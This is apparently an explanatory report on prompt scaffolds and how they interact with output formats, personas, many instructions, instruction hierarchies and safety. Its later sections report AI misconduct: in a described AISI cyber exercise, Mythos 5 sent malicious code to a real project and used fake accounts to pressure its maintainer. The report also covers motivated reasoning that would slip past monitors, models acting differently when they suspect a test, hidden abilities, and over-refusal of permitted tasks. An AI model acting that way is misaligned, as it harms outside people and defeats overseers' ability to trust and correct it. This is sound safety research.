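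An experiment could measure the effect by running the three-way test proposed for fading scaffolds (none, old or fresh) on the same hard, open-ended problems at turns 1, 5, 20 and 50. If L(t) is the lift from a fresh scaffold at turn t, then L(20) − L(1) is how much that lift has changed by turn 20. If accuracy without a scaffold falls but L stays the same, the model has become worse at the problems, but the scaffold still helps as much as before. If L shrinks, repeating the scaffold won't fully restore its benefit.

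One version of the test should put all the earlier text into a single long message, to separate the effect of having many turns from the effect of length. Researchers should also check whether the replies contain actual reasoning, and run the models with built-in thinking both on and off.

The experiment would need many problems because it compares two lifts, each measured with error. If a scaffold switches a fifth of the answers between right and wrong, it would take about 3,500 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in lift, and about 310 for a 10-point change.

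Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Rodionov and colleagues came closest when they tested the maximum-effort prompt with and without a long text, but did not vary the number of turns. Kartáč and colleagues tested their reasoning instruction only inside the dialogue, so its effect there cannot be compared with its effect on isolated questions.

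## What happens when a scaffold meets a persona or a format instruction?

Developers rarely use a scaffold on its own. A product's prompt may also give the model a character to play, a format for its answers and a long list of rules. These instructions can contradict the scaffold, for example by limiting answers to two sentences when the scaffold calls for careful reasoning. They can also leave the model no place to write its reasoning, or be so numerous that the model follows some and neglects the rest.

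### Instructions that contradict each other

The prompt for Jo's coaching product probably had all of these problems. It included the four headings that had worked well on the car wash question, but it also set a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which is hardly enough to fill four headings.

The reply that opened with "Short answer: Walk." is Jo's best evidence that the model answered too early, but it came from a separate manual test. In the main experiment, Jo's automatic check found that none of the 20 replies with one user profile mentioned the need for the car, and only 7 of 20 did with the other. So the model usually failed to reach the right answer at all, rather than reaching it too late.

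Some contradictions disappear when a model reasons out of sight, as with the letter-only prompt in Ku's law school test.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A format can block reasoning without mentioning it. Many developers ask for replies in JSON, a text format that labels each value so that software can find it. Suppose a prompt asks how many pieces result from cutting a triangle along two parallel lines, and requires a reply in this form:

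{"answer": "...", "reasoning": "..."}

The model writes from left to right, so when the answer field comes first, it has to give a number within its first few tokens, and the "reasoning" field can then only justify that number. Putting the "reasoning" field first lets the model work out, before it answers, that one cut makes two pieces and that the second cut, which never crosses the first, makes three.

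Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, tested both orders with GPT-4o on a set of reasoning questions that included this one. Accuracy was 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. The 95% intervals are wide (35 to 58% and 23 to 45%), but a question-by-question comparison found a significant difference. Both forms had the same fields, so only the order can explain the difference.

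Developers can accidentally make a model give its answer before its reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that on one task GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every reply in JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. A post on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, quotes documentation saying that the Gemini API sorted fields alphabetically by default, which puts "answer" before "reasoning". Google may have changed this since, but checking the raw output is still worthwhile, and naming the reasoning field "analysis" would place it before "answer".

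Leaving out the reasoning field altogether can be much worse. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard competition maths problems and asked for increasingly elaborate JSON. These are the average percentages correct over three runs:

| Requested output | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 56.3 | 59.0 | 86.0 |
| JSON, answer only | 17.0 | 53.7 | 89.7 |
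| JSON, one reasoning field | 58.7 | 58.3 | 90.3 |
| JSON, separate steps | 54.3 | 47.1 | 86.0 |
| JSON, long nested form | 42.3 | 36.3 | 55.3 |

GPT-4o lost almost 40 points when the JSON had only an answer field, and adding a single reasoning field recovered the entire loss. The other two models lost little or nothing, perhaps because they wrote their reasoning outside the JSON, which the prompt did not prevent.

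The long form hurt all three models, but not for the same reason. About half of Haiku's replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and raising the limit to 8,192 recovered most of its loss. GPT-4o-mini never ran out of tokens. In a related comparison, it lost 28 points with the JSON form and about 9 with a long prose prompt that asked for the same analysis without JSON, so most of its loss came from the format.

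Fan concludes that strong models have enough spare capacity to follow a format without scoring lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both with and without the long form. But when Fan later reran a Sonnet test that had given 93% with this form, it scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the service behind the model. That may be right, but it makes the Sonnet results weak evidence that formats don't hurt strong models.

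### The dispute over JSON

Tam and colleagues started the debate in 2024 by reporting that format restrictions made models reason worse. On the GSM8K maths problems, requiring a fixed JSON format lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 76.0% to 49.3% but left Gemini 1.5 Flash at about 89%. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON replies had parsing errors, so much of the drop may be unrelated to reasoning. JSON sometimes helped on classification tasks, and Gemini was much better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses when it answered in JSON.

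In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed the prompts. Kurt was writing for .txt, which sells software for enforcing formats, but the main complaint was easy to check. In a task that required joining the last letters of four names, one prompt for Llama-3-8B included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. With a clearer prompt and a matching example, the model got 77% right when software enforced the JSON and 73% when it did not.

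In Kurt's rerun, however, the prompt asked for JSON in both conditions, so the comparison measured how enforcing the format affects performance, not how requesting it does.

*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) compared enforced JSON with ordinary text. Llama-3-8B did about as well with either, and so did GPT-4o-mini on two of the three tasks. But on a task of tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with enforced JSON. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap widened to 92.7% against 65.9%. Kurt was right that bad prompts had exaggerated the problem, but better prompts did not remove it for every model.

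### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separately measured the accuracy lost when a prompt requests a format and when software also enforces it. They tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems in four formats, including JSON and XML. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with a request alone, and 55.7% with enforcement added. Most of the loss therefore came from the request, including in replies that ignored the format. Enforcement raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

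One likely reason is that the format request made models write less. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, but this included replies that became much longer, so shorter replies can't be the whole explanation.

Enforcement itself is simple. At each step, the software deletes the tokens that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this cannot lower the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. Let P(Y) be the probability that the model writes the correct answer Y in the required format, and let Z_t be the share of probability on allowed tokens at step t as it writes Y. Enforcement changes the probability to

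P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P(Y). For example, suppose a model writes the correct answer in the right format 60% of the time, and 20% of its replies break the format at the first token. Enforcing the format then raises its success rate to 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%.

The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, and it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. It therefore doesn't support using a form that makes the model answer too early. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, enforcing the format matched or beat using the same prompt without enforcement. The gains were largest, up to 17.4 points, when the software also had information about the answer, such as that it had exactly four letters.

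Newer models seem to lose little accuracy when a format is enforced or requested in the prompt. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that enforcement changed the accuracy of extracted values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points on three models, including GPT-5.4, though it tested only 115 items. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format.

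In the one exception, GPT-5.4 nano's score on maths problems fell by 59 points when software enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The reply was valid XML, so a developer who checks only whether replies parse would miss the failure. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns about the same outcome in small models and calls it "wrong answer, valid schema".

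### Do models that reason first escape the cost?

On problems with a right answer, a scaffold and a format instruction are mostly compatible. When Lee and colleagues turned on built-in thinking in the six open-weight models, average scores with a required format were at most about 3 points below the free-text scores with thinking, and often above them. The models had finished reasoning before they began the formatted reply.

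The evidence from stronger models is consistent with this but limited. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 competition problems. It scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON with extended thinking off, and 94.7% in JSON with it on. Neither gap between JSON and free text was statistically significant.

Thinking did little to protect the quality of writing. Asking Qwen3-8B to write in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, lowered the writing's quality rating by 13.7 points with thinking off and by 11.9 with it on. Most of the loss remained when the judge saw the prose without the markup. A model can solve a maths problem before formatting the answer, but it has to compose an essay while writing the markup.

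### Reasoning first and formatting second

The most thoroughly tested remedy is to split the work into two requests. The first includes the scaffold but no format instruction, and the second asks the model to convert its answer to the required format. Lee and colleagues found that, with thinking off, this significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Turning on thinking instead helped in 43 comparisons and gave a larger average gain (9.2 points against 6.8), but it hurt in 11.

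Using one request to answer and a second to convert the answer takes roughly twice as many tokens. The converted answers also sometimes scored well above the original free text, though conversion alone should not raise the score. The second request may have given the model another chance at the problem, or made correct answers easier for the scoring software to find. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, a 32-billion-parameter model converted the answers of much smaller models, which may also have helped.

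Fan got much of the benefit in a single reply by telling the model to reason before writing the JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.4% when it reasoned inside the long form, 56.7% when it reasoned first, and 59.6% in free text. Haiku scored 54.3%, 82.0% and 89.0% in the same three conditions.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes how software can also make the switch. The model reasons freely, and the software starts enforcing the format when the model tries to end its reply. This guarantees a valid format and adds only 5 to 20 tokens. Developers who can't use this method should at least avoid making a model answer a hard question directly in a function call, where it writes only the inputs for a piece of software. In Fan's test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 10% this way, compared with 60% in free text.

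A format can also include a scaffold. Nguyen and colleagues enforced a format in which every reply began with "Let's think step by step". This generally improved maths scores, but Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6 points on a recent competition.

### Expert personas

Prompts often begin by telling the model it is an expert. In *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), personas such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions. Personas with expertise in the wrong field sometimes lowered it.

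This contradicts common advice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why you shouldn't ask chatbots to act like an expert* notes that guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to assign roles. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in the article that when language models first came out, people assumed personas would help, "but it matters less today". One plausible reason is that a current model already tries to answer a physics question as a competent physicist would, so the persona adds little.

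Personas can still improve tone and safety, according to newer research described by Search Engine Journal, but they lowered factual accuracy in the same research. The gains and the losses were largest in models trained most heavily to follow instructions. If that holds up, better instruction-following will make personas riskier for factual work.

An expert persona doesn't seem to stop a scaffold from working. Jo's successful prompt combined the four headings with the same expert-advisor role that had failed on its own. The details of a character may matter more. In the coaching product, the model played a job applicant, and it did worse when applying to Anthropic than to OpenAI, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The difference is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.02), but it comes from one question, and nobody could have predicted which applicant would do better.

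When a product needs a character, the model could apply the two-step method by solving the problem in a neutral voice and then rewriting the answer in character. None of the format studies tested this, but it should work for the same reason, provided the second request includes an instruction not to change the content.

### Does an ignorant character suppress the ability?

Basil and colleagues also told models to answer as a layperson, a young child or a toddler, which often reduced accuracy. A model that plays a toddler faithfully should get PhD-level physics questions wrong, so its score reflects the persona as well as the model's ability.

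The persona changes only the prompt, so a model that fails when playing a toddler but succeeds with an ordinary prompt still has the ability. It is less clear whether a model playing the toddler works out the right answer and hides it, or produces childish text without working on the problem.

Accuracy can sometimes be used to distinguish these two explanations. On a four-option test, a model that guesses gets about 25% right. If it scored 10% on 200 questions while playing a toddler, that would be about five standard errors below chance. It must then have used some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. A score close to 25% would fit either explanation.

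If the model answered correctly after being asked to drop the character, that would show that the ability survived, but not that the model had used it the first time, because it could have solved the problem afresh. A better experiment would let the model reason privately before replying as the toddler. If the private reasoning reached the right answer and the reply did not, the persona would have changed only what the model said. If the reasoning was childish too, the persona would have affected how the model solved the problem, and a scaffold such as "think step by step" would probably produce reasoning that was still childish.

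This matters for evaluation because an ignorant persona works much like the password locks that researchers use to hide abilities. An evaluator who knows about the persona can easily remove it. But a product's prompt might contain a milder version, such as a cheerful assistant who keeps everything simple, and a tester who sees only the product could mistake the character's limits for the model's.

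### How many instructions can a model follow at once?

Even compatible instructions get harder to follow as they accumulate, partly because the model has more chances to miss one.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) combined up to five formatting requirements with school maths problems. With one requirement and no maths, all three models complied every time. With five, the share of replies that met every requirement was 55% for o4-mini, 65% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 95% for Llama-3.3-70B. When three maths problems were added, the share fell to 32.5% for o4-mini and 75% for Llama, but stayed at 65% for DeepSeek. These figures are rough because each condition had only about 10 to 20 replies per model.

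When Mittal added a maths problem to a writing task, models often left out a required closing phrase but almost always avoided banned words. If the same is true of scaffolds, models may be more likely to skip "check your answer before you finish" than an instruction about how to begin.

Formatting requirements also lowered accuracy in maths, by 3 to 11 points with one problem and one requirement. Mittal highlights a much larger fall for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but the first figure is for one problem without a requirement and the second is for three problems with a requirement. The 2,048-token limit on each response may also have shortened its reasoning.

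Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured the load more precisely by asking GPT-4o mini to replace words in meaningless text, with one rule for each word. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. The 95% applies to each replacement, so the chance of getting 37 all right is about 15% if they are independent.

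GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, but stronger models have limits too. Kutomanov cites work by Eliav in which all five models broke at least one rule in almost every reply once they had 80 rules to follow.

Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt is a popular remedy, but it helps less than Mittal's main result suggests. Compliance with a single requirement rose from 66–88% to 90–100% when the prompt put the requirement under a prominent heading and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." But the new prompt also dropped the original writing task, so the model had less to do. When Mittal added only the reminder to otherwise identical prompts, compliance rose by an average of between 1.7 and 5.8 points, and in some conditions it fell.

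That reminder was general and did not restate any requirement. Repeating the requirements themselves may work better. Kutomanov cites MMMT-IF, a test of long conversations in which the share of requirements that models followed rose by 22.3 points on average when all of them were listed again at the end. The requirements had been given one at a time over as many as 20 turns, so the list also meant that models didn't have to find them in the conversation.

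Nobody has shown that moving or repeating a scaffold restores its effect in a crowded prompt. Jo proposes testing the four headings at the start, middle and end of the coaching prompt. If they worked at the end, their position was probably the problem. If they still failed, the developer would have to remove the lines that contradict them.

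## What happens when a scaffold meets a safety instruction?

Some instructions in a product's prompt are meant to prevent harm, and models also learn safety rules in training. Most scaffolds are compatible with both. For example, a model can work through a medical question step by step and still decline to recommend a dose. But asking a model to reason can make its behaviour more or less safe, and a refusal can be mistaken for an inability to answer.

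### Whose instruction comes first?

A model reads the developer's rules, the user's question and any retrieved web page as one sequence of tokens. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compares this to a computer that gives every program full access to the system, including programs written by strangers. Operating systems avoid the problem by giving programs different privileges. The paper proposes the same for models, so that when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one from the more privileged source. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives the usual order as the system message, then the user, then the output of tools, which includes retrieved text.

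Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts between higher- and lower-priority instructions. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), this taught the model to ignore a lower-priority request when it conflicted with a higher-priority one, and otherwise to follow it. So a model should normally follow a user's "think step by step". If the developer has told it to keep account details private and the user asks to see all its working, it should still reason step by step but leave those details out of its answer. It need not follow a scaffold in a retrieved web page, because the user only asked it to read the page.

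OpenAI ranks instructions by authority in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it last revised on October 29, 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this chain of command essentially unchanged. Only the Spec itself can contain "root-level" instructions, the highest kind. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can override guidelines, which are weak defaults. A scaffold that changes how the model works will mostly affect these lower levels.

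OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the document that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

### How well do models keep to the order?

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models and found that they prioritised inconsistently between conflicting system and user instructions, even when the conflict was about simple formatting. The models strongly favoured certain kinds of instruction, whether these came from the system message or the user. Better prompts and fine-tuning helped only modestly.

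Such preferences can make a model look obedient by accident. Suppose the system message asks for French and the user asks for English. A model that prefers French passes the test without considering which instruction has priority. If the evaluator swaps the instructions, the same model fails, so it scores 50% on the pair. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* describes training on such pairs, which should make it harder for a model to succeed by favouring one kind of instruction.

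A second benchmark from 2025, IHEval, added the conversation history as a fourth source, ranked between the user and tool outputs. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that performance on IHEval dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and that stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little. A scaffold such as "the developer's rules come first" is evidently weak, then. The paper concludes from this and later work that it is hard to make models reliable at handling such conflicts without additional training.

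Newer benchmarks separate failures to prioritize the right instruction from other failures. XIH-Bench, the test in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, first gives the model only the higher-priority instruction and then adds a conflicting one. If a model follows the first instruction 90% of the time when it appears alone and 60% of the time under conflict, the conflict accounts for 30 percentage points of failure and the other 10 have other causes. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) also includes requests with no conflict, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything.

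The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of levels. Three levels form three pairs, while the five levels proposed in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) form ten. A model that handles conflicts between one pair well may do badly on another.

### Does reasoning make a model safer?

In an early study, *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to questions about stereotypes and to harmful requests. This made the GPT-3 models they tested more likely to give biased or harmful answers. The problem grew with model size but shrank in models that were better at following instructions.

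The stereotype questions suggest one likely reason. The right answer to these is often that the text doesn't give enough information to choose between two people. A model that answers immediately may give that answer, but writing out reasons first can easily lead it to choose one of them. These models had learned to reason from ordinary text, and nobody had trained them to consider safety while reasoning.

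OpenAI later did that with a method it called deliberative alignment (2024). First, a model answered prompts that included the relevant safety rules and wrote out how the rules applied. Another model, which could also see the rules, picked out the good examples. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules by itself. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge that could see the rules. OpenAI reported that this made its models better at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

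Training replaced text that once had to be in the prompt, as it did with "think step by step". But a model that can reason about rules can also use that ability to get around them. The best evidence of this in 2026 comes from a security incident.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

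A factual mistake is a natural explanation for the attack, since the model had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces the history with a summary to keep the model from running out of room. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

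With about four edits to correct the facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task instead of answering, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added an explicit instruction not to attack. This cut the attacks to 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 31%). So a direct prohibition worked much better than facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion. But the researchers added it on top of the 16 edits, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work alone. They also note that developers would usually put such a rule in the system or user prompt, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

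Six of the seven models in this test, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Claude Opus 5.5, the one model that never attacked, more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, so its restraint may not carry over to real work.

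More reasoning would not necessarily have prevented the attacks. These models reasoned at length, but only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. When they did, that reasoning often included a claim that the targets were simulated. Mythos 5 inferred from a configuration file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusions seem to depend on what would let the model finish its task.

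That is also a problem for anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

As with the car wash question, having the right fact did not reliably lead to the right action. A scaffold like Jo's headings could make the model state who an action affects, and whether the task permits it, before it acts. The replay did not test this, because the researchers asked their questions and did not then continue the task. The scaffold might help, but a model that produces invalid arguments could use the extra space to write more of them. The scaffold could also alert the model that it was in a safety test, which would make a good result hard to interpret.

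Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0 to 8%. Later Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test more often. GPT-6 Astra is also difficult to judge because it stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it may have behaved differently on the real internet.

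OpenAI's revised Spec covers this situation in a root-level instruction, which Mowshowitz quotes. Models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. This rule seems sensible, since wrongly believing that nothing is real does far more harm than the opposite mistake. The AISI report came out six days before the Spec, so its results don't show whether the rule works.

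### Refusals that look like inability

Safety training also affects ability scores, because most scoring software counts a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score is

(1 − r) × a.

A model that refuses 25 of 100 questions and answers 60 of the other 75 correctly scores 60%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 80%, and its accuracy without refusals could be from 60% to 85%. If a scaffold reduces the refusals to 5 while accuracy on the answered questions stays at 80%, the score rises 16 points to 76%, although the model has become no better at solving problems.

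Reporting refusals separately reveals such a lift. Leaving refused questions out of the score works less well, because models may refuse the hardest questions more often and the scaffold may change which questions remain.

Refusing harmless requests is still common. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, tested 13 models as agents with tools in simulated workplaces, where some requests were legitimate and others broke the rules. An assistant might be allowed to summarise a sales report, for example, but not to send customer records to an outsider. These are the rates for six of the models, in per cent:

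| Model | Did something prohibited | Refused something permitted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58 | 33 |

Across the 13 models, those that refused more legitimate requests also tended to do more prohibited things, with a correlation of about 0.94. If the models differed only in how cautious they were, the correlation would be negative. Weaker models seem to have trouble telling the two kinds of request apart, so they make both mistakes. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, though, because Llama's rates for completing and refusing permitted tasks, 97% and 10%, add up to more than 100% and so can't be shares of the same set of conversations.

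A general instruction to be careful is therefore unlikely to fix a model that misjudges requests. The model may just comply with fewer prohibited requests and refuse more permitted ones. An evaluator should test any safety instruction on matched pairs of requests, one permitted and one prohibited, for the same reason that the car wash question had to be paired with a gift-card question.

Evaluators try to remove refusals altogether to measure a model's most dangerous capabilities. Some of the protection comes from separate software that blocks certain requests or replies, which a developer can turn off without changing the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard practice to run hacking tests without the released models' cyber safeguards, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing with some filters disabled and internet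 access available.

Turning off a filter doesn't remove refusals that the model learned in training. To test without those refusals, a developer can use a version that never had refusal training, often called a "helpful-only" model. Its weights differ from the released model's, so its score is only indirect evidence about the released one. It is still good evidence for a safety decision, because someone may find a way around the refusals. But the score doesn't measure how well the released model does users' work with its safeguards on, which is what most users want to know.

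Such tests can be dangerous. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompt stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In the AISI replay, by contrast, Mythos 5 attacked even when the summary gave it the correct facts.

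Refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that refuses to help with safety research can't sabotage it, so a low sabotage rate may partly reflect refusals. When UK AISI ran sabotage tests in early 2026, the newer models refused to help with safety research substantially less often than earlier ones. Their sabotage rates can therefore be compared directly with the earlier models' only if refusals are counted too.

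### Safety in long conversations

In August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give a reply that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not publish how often this happens.

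A longer conversation would produce more failures even if the safeguards stayed equally strong. If each risky request has a 1% chance of getting an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one is about 14% after 15 such requests and 39% after 50. To show that the safeguards weaken, researchers have to compare replies to the same request early and late in a conversation.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this by giving agents harmful and harmless tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of filler. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% when random tokens were added after the task. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% with more filler, though the paper gives the final rate as about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

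Grok refused less often but did not do more harm, because it had largely lost the ability to do either harmless or harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens, its score on harmless tasks fell to zero and its score on harmful ones dropped severely. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals in other models had nothing to do with safety training, since a confused model may say it can't help and a judge will count that as a refusal.

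These results are weak evidence about ordinary chats. The filler was random tokens, and most of it came after the task, while in a real chat the history comes before the latest request. Performance declined more slowly when the filler came first. The test used 44 basic tasks, so if each ran once, a refusal rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The safest conclusion is that a refusal rate measured on short prompts doesn't predict the rate in a long context, or even whether it will be higher or lower.

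Realistic conversations add another difficulty because the user can adapt. In the tests by Asif and colleagues, which averaged 14.7 turns, some agents behaved safely for several steps and failed later. The simulated users changed their approach when agents refused, so the users' persistence, rather than the length of the conversation, may have caused the late failures. Distinguishing between these causes would require a control conversation with the same number of harmless turns before the same final request.

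Repeating the safety rules may counter some of the general drift that affects other instructions, but it won't solve this problem on its own. A separate filter that reads only the latest message isn't affected by the conversation's length, but it will miss a harmful plan that a user has split into innocent-looking requests. Catching that requires a check that reads the whole conversation, and if a language model does the checking, it too has to work reliably on long text.
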